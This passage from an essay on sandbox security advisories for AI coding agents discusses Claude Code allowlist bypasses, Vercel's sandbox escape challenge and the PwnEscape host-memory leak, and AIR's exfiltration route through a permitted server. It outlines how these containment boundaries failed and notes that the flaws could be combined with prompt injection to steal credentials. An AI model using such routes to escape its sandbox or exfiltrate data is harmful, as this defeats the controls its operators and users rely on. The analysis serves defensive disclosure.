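| Promise that failed | "Commands can write only to the project folder and to folders on the writable list." The promise about permitted websites failed in the same way |
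| How to check for harm | Find the resumed sessions in ExampleBox's log. Look for files that changed during them in folders you had removed, and for connections to websites you had removed |
| What to do now | Install version 2.4.2 and restore any files that changed without your knowledge |
| Limit that remains | A running session doesn't notice new settings. End the session to apply them |

An advisory based only on the original report would have left out the websites and the last row, because both came from the search for variants.

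An advisory also has to stay correct after publication. AlmaLinux (2026), a Linux distribution, handled this well in its notice about a kernel flaw. The first version, published on 15 May, sent readers to test releases of the patched kernels. A day later the kernels were ready for general use, so AlmaLinux put the new instructions at the top, changed the title, and recorded each change with its date and time. Readers who had followed the first instructions could see what was different.

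Customers of a hosted sandbox can't look up a version number or install a fix themselves, so they depend even more on the notice. After the kernel flaw Copy Fail became public, E2B suggested asking providers that run sandboxes in containers whether they had patched every host, how long the hosts had been vulnerable, and whether one customer could have tampered with file data that another customer's sandbox used. E2B sells a competing product, so it had an interest in raising these questions, but they are still good ones. A provider that answered them in its advisory would save its customers from having to ask.

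### Two Claude Code flaws with little notice

Anthropic fixed two flaws in Claude Code's network limits, one in November 2025 and one in March 2026, and told users very little about either. Aonan Guan, a security researcher who reported both, has publicly objected to this. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* gives his account and Anthropic's reply.

The November flaw in Anthropic's sandbox library left the network open when a policy named no permitted domains. According to the documentation, an empty list meant no network access. Lists with at least one domain worked properly, so the flaw affected people who had chosen the strictest setting. Another researcher raised the problem on GitHub on 18 November, and Guan reported it to Anthropic three days later. Anthropic fixed the library on 24 November and Claude Code on 26 November, in version 2.0.55.

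That was fast, but the release note for version 2.0.55 mentioned only a correction to how the proxy looks up hostnames. In December Anthropic published CVE-2025-66479, rated 1.8 out of 10 for severity, and listed the library as the affected product. Guan complained that this was "a library most Claude Code users do not know exists by name".

In the March flaw, the proxy and the operating system could read the same hostname differently. The proxy approved a permitted destination, and the operating system then connected to another one. The designers had assumed that both would always read a hostname the same way. Anthropic published corrected library code on 27 March 2026 and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan reported the flaw through HackerOne on 3 April, and Anthropic marked his report as a duplicate.

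Guan objected that Anthropic had not assigned the flaw a CVE number or mentioned it in the release notes. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its security team had found and fixed the flaw before his report arrived.

Together, the two sides have supplied most of what an advisory would contain:

| What a user needs | Empty allowlist, November 2025 | Misread hostname, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | Before 2.0.55 | Before 2.1.88 according to Anthropic, before 2.1.90 according to Guan |
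| Affected settings | An empty list of permitted domains | A list of permitted domains. Guan's example used an entry that covers all of a site's subdomains |
| Period of exposure | 20 October to 26 November 2025 | 20 October 2025 to 31 March 2026, or slightly later by Guan's account |
| Promise that failed | An empty list means no network access | Commands can reach only the listed domains |
| How to check for harm | Look for any outbound connection from the sandbox | Compare the servers that the computer contacted with the list |
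| Official notice | A CVE record for the library | No CVE number and no release note, according to Guan |

The checks for harm are inferred from how the flaws worked. For the March flaw, the proxy's log probably won't help, because the proxy received a permitted name. A user would need other records, such as those from a company firewall.

The duplicate ruling looks fair, since Anthropic's dated public change came a week before Guan's report. But the ruling only establishes who found the flaw first, which matters for the bounty. Claude Code's users had a faulty filter for more than five months either way, and Anthropic didn't explain in its reply why it hadn't told them.

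For four days, attackers could study the corrected code Anthropic had published while the newest release of Claude Code was still vulnerable. After that, saying nothing about the fix mainly kept the news from users. There are still some arguments for keeping quiet. A notice draws attackers' attention while some people still run the old version, and if most copies of Claude Code update automatically, most users already had the fix when Guan wrote in.

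An update also can't recover credentials stolen in January. Guan pointed out that an attacker could have combined the flaw with prompt injection to take tokens and other credentials. Users who receive the update without learning about the flaw have no reason to replace theirs.

Anthropic was technically right to attach the November CVE number to the library, since the library contained the mistake and other products may use it. But Anthropic had made the promise to Claude Code's users, and it could have published a notice for them as well. Vercel published its own notice for its web framework, Next.js, when the React2Shell flaw in React affected it. Anthropic has done the same for other flaws, including the one with the missing settings file, which has a CVE record for Claude Code itself.

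Without an official notice, details remain unsettled. Someone who stayed on version 2.1.88 for a month can't tell whether they had the fix, because Anthropic and Guan name different versions. Guan has also given two periods for the November flaw. A maker can settle such questions from its own release records, which outsiders can't see.

### Adding a condition or redefining the terms

A maker that publishes a good advisory still has to decide what to do with the claim. *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), by the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos, is about much the same decision. In it, an imaginary class discusses a theorem about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The theorem is that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, always equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A student then brings up a cube with a smaller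 cube-shaped hollow inside it. The hollow doubles every count, so the formula gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

One student insists that the hollow cube was never a real polyhedron and proposes a definition that excludes it. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. It can save the theorem from any counterexample, since the student can always change the definition again, but nobody finds out what went wrong. A more cautious response is to restrict the theorem to convex solids, which have no dents, holes or hollows. That is safe, but it excludes many solids for which the theorem is also true.

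Lakatos prefers to go back to the proof. Its first step is to remove one face and stretch the rest of the surface out flat, as if it were rubber. That doesn't work for the hollow cube, because its inner surface is a separate piece that stays closed. Everyone had assumed, without noticing, that any solid's surface could be stretched flat this way. The class therefore adds this condition to the theorem, which now covers only solids that meet it. Another counterexample later forces them to add a second condition.

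Lakatos wrote about mathematics, and Böhme has used Lakatos's ideas to describe software security in general. The comparison with containment claims below is my own.

A maker can withdraw its claim altogether, as Anthropic in effect did with its early promise that Claude Code's sandbox fully isolates a successful prompt injection. If the maker has no fix and isn't sure when the claim still holds, withdrawing it is the only honest choice. But customers then don't know how much of the old promise they can rely on.

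If the claim still holds for some versions or settings, the maker can limit it to those. "From version 2.0.55, an empty list blocks all traffic" is a good limit because the cause was a plain coding mistake that has been fixed. But limiting a claim to certain settings can give up too much. If OpenAI had responded to the Docker finding by limiting its whole claim for Codex to the default settings, anyone who turned on network access would have lost every promise, including those unrelated to Docker.

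Naming the hidden assumption is usually better, because customers then know what to check. Anthropic did this after the attack on Claude Cowork, when it concluded that allowing an address also allows every function available there. Customers can apply that to their own allowlists, including entries no researcher has attacked.

The maker can also rule the case out of scope. That's fair if it announced the exclusion beforehand, as Vercel did with escapes that leave the container but stay inside the microVM. If the maker adds an exclusion after the report, and it fits the reported case exactly, that is monster-barring.

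A redefinition can be hard to spot because it may be phrased as a condition. Nobody could refute the claim "the microVM contains hostile code, provided the host's kernel has no flaw that lets the code out", because any escape would show that the kernel had such a flaw. "Provided the host runs this kernel build or a later one" is a real condition, since an engineer can check the build before anyone attacks, and an escape from a host that meets the condition would make the claim false. Customers of a hosted service can't check the build themselves, so the provider has to publish it.

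### What the Vercel challenge found

Vercel's challenge closed on 1 September 2026, and Vercel had planned another month to assess the reports. It had published its findings by 15 October. According to Yibelo, whose team at the security company pwn.ai took part, the team's finding was the only critical one in Vercel's final tally. Vercel called it the most important report of the programme.

The finding was CVE-2026-99999, or PwnEscape, the flaw in Linux networking code that exposed the memory of Vercel's hosts. The kernel's developers had assumed that the virtual machine could not change a network packet after the kernel had checked it.

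The first public statements about the flaw overstated it. On 3 October Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, wrote that the company had "confirmed a KVM 0day". KVM is the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, and a 0day, or zero-day, is a flaw that has no fix yet. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) also quoted Yibelo, who claimed a "full VM escape zeroday" that led from a virtual machine to administrator control of the host.

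Rauch named the wrong component, so an operator who read his post would have watched for a KVM patch and might have ignored one for networking code. Yibelo's statement was true of his own machines, but next to Rauch's confirmation it sounded as if he had taken over Vercel's hosts. Both men or their organisations later gave narrower accounts. Yibelo told The Hacker News that his result was "not a claim of root command execution in any vendor's production environment". His article still has "KVM Escape" in its title, but a caption explains that this refers to the boundary his team crossed in its own tests, not to the code that contained the bug.

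The early announcement also left operators without a patch to install. When Firerun covered it on 5 October, there was no CVE number or list of affected kernels either. The fix entered the main Linux kernel on 14 October, according to DonWeb News's *PwnEscape* (2026), and AlmaLinux had patched kernels ready for testing two days later. Eleven days is a long time for even a vague hint to be public, since Yibelo's team had found the flaw within three days, using GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. According to Yibelo, Vercel had reduced the risk by privately warning other affected providers.

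### How both sides should word the result

Published accounts of PwnEscape cover several results, and the evidence for them is not equally strong. Careful wording would keep them apart:

| Result | Where it happened | What the reporter can write | What Vercel can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading host memory | Vercel's production system | "Code in a Vercel sandbox read memory from its host" | "Until we updated our hosts, code in a sandbox could read some of their memory" |
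| Crashing a host | Machines that pwn.ai had set up to match Vercel's | "The same flaw crashed our copies of the host" | "The flaw could probably have crashed our hosts. Nobody tried it in production" |
| Administrator control of a host | pwn.ai's machines | "We took control of a host in our laboratory" | "Nobody has shown this on our hosts, and we have not ruled it out" |
| Reading a customer's data | Nowhere | "We did not read any customer's data" | "No report showed anyone reading a customer's data" |

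The crash would probably also work on Vercel's hosts, since pwn.ai had copied their setup and a crash takes only two packets. Gaining administrator control there is less certain, because such attacks often depend on small details of the machine. Yibelo's team is also holding back the full method for a later article, so outsiders can't yet reproduce its strongest result.

The last row is easy to misread. The Hacker News reports Vercel's statement that nobody in the challenge had shown access to a customer's files, secrets or application data, but the flaw might still be able to expose them. Each packet could carry about 32 bytes of host memory, and the code could keep sending packets. A megabyte would take about 31,000 packets, which a server can send within seconds. Memory on a shared host may well contain fragments of other customers' data. Testers acting in good faith also stop before reading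 a stranger's secrets, which partly explains why nobody demonstrated such access.

Firerun repeated a report that Vercel had paid $50,000, its maximum bounty. The maximum was for reading or changing another customer's data, so someone who knew only the amount might conclude that this had happened. But Vercel may have decided that access to host memory was serious enough to deserve the same payment. It could have prevented the confusion by stating the reason next to the amount.

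Yibelo's article is similarly ambiguous. He writes that PwnEscape and a separate report about the network had together "accomplished both network and host escape goals". According to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, the goals for the first half of the challenge were to reach the host, or to reach or crash another customer's sandbox. Reading the host's memory arguably counts as reaching the host, but many readers will take "host escape" to mean running code there.

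The severity ratings are no clearer. DonWeb News reports that the kernel's maintainers gave the flaw 9.3 out of 10, Red Hat gave it 8.8, and Ubuntu rated it medium. In their record, the maintainers also class the attack as local, because the attacker must already be running code in a virtual machine. A sandbox provider gives every customer this access, so it should treat the flaw as open to anyone who can create an account. The local classification is more reassuring for a company that runs only its own software.

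### A partial fix and a leak without one

Vercel had promised to turn the techniques from the challenge into permanent improvements to its boundary, but this repair also depended on Linux developers. Michael S. Tsirkin of Red Hat wrote the kernel fix, which adds a check at five places in the networking code, just before the kernel acts on the information from the virtual machine. Tsirkin calls the fix "a defence in depth measure", and it doesn't replace a fuller check on packets as they enter the kernel.

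Five places is more than a point fix needs, but the fuller check would come closer to a class fix. Yibelo's team also warns that similar mistakes could exist elsewhere in the networking code. A provider that installs the fix can therefore say it has closed the known route, but not yet that code in a virtual machine has no way to corrupt the host's handling of packets. Starting with a partial fix was still sensible, because the alternative was to leave every host open while developers worked on a larger change.

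Vercel had no fix for its other problem that week, the leak that let code in Vercel Sandbox send data out through an approved server. AIR made the leak public on 12 October. Niv Hoffman, AIR's chief technology officer, told Smalley that Vercel had asked for more time because it didn't yet know how to close the leak. Vercel didn't immediately answer Smalley's request for comment.

Hoffman called the leak very hard to patch, because the firewall detects only a connection the customer has permitted. AIR found no evidence that anyone had used the leak against real customers but couldn't rule it out. Hoffman thinks the flaw had existed for a long time.

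Whether AIR should have published is debatable. Attackers learned that the route existed before Vercel could close it, and it's hard to judge whether AIR gave Vercel a fair chance without knowing how long it waited after contacting the company. But customers could also use the information to shorten their allowlists, remove secrets the agent didn't need, and leave the remaining credentials to the firewall. If AIR had waited for a patch that nobody knew how to write, those customers would have kept trusting the allowlist.

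The two cases also differ in who could check the claims. Vercel confirmed the memory leak in PwnEscape, and the kernel developers published a fix that anyone can read. For the network leak, the public account comes from AIR, a company that sells security products for AI. The account describes a specific demonstration, which is some evidence for the leak, and Hoffman reports that Vercel was looking for a patch. Even without a fix, a short public statement from Vercel confirming or disputing the leak would have helped customers more than silence.

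Vercel could have corrected its claim that same day, because correcting it takes no new code. A maker can stop promising that a leak is impossible before it has a fix.

### The claim before and after

Vercel's description of its design before the challenge, which IT Brief New Zealand reported, and the challenge's rules together amounted to roughly the following claim:

> Each sandbox runs in its own microVM. Hostile code that controls everything inside the microVM cannot reach the host or another customer's sandbox. If the customer has set a restrictive network policy, the code can send data only to destinations the policy allows.

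PwnEscape contradicts the second sentence and AIR's leak contradicts the third. Vercel confirmed the PwnEscape finding and didn't defend the second sentence by redefining the boundary. It could have argued that the microVM had worked perfectly because the flaw was in the host's networking code. But customers had relied on the promise that code couldn't reach the host, and it makes no difference to them which part of the host let it through.

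An honest revision would name the networking code as part of what the boundary depends on. The version below is an illustration, not Vercel's wording, and only Vercel can fill in the dates:

> This claim applies to Vercel Sandbox from [date and time], when every host was running a kernel with the fix for CVE-2026-99999. Hostile code that controls everything inside its microVM cannot read the host's memory, run code on the host, or read, change or crash another customer's sandbox. This protection depends on the host's networking code as well as on the microVM. The kernel fix is partial, and we will update this notice when a fuller one is in place. If the customer has set a restrictive network policy, the firewall limits which servers the code can contact directly, but it does not stop a permitted server from passing data to another server. Researchers have shown one way to make a permitted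 server do this, and we do not yet have a fix. From [date] until [date], code in a sandbox could read some of the host's memory. No report has shown anyone reading a customer's data. We [have/have not] searched our logs for signs of this.

The revised claim about the host still uses "cannot", so one canary read from another customer's sandbox would refute it. Vercel could have written "has no known way to" instead. That wording would have been safer for the company, but it would have told customers only what Vercel knew.

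The network promise has become much weaker, and some of that change should be permanent. If Vercel fixes AIR's leak, it can delete the sentence about that leak. It should keep the preceding sentence, because a permitted server may have other functions that pass data on, as Anthropic's own service did in the attack on Cowork.
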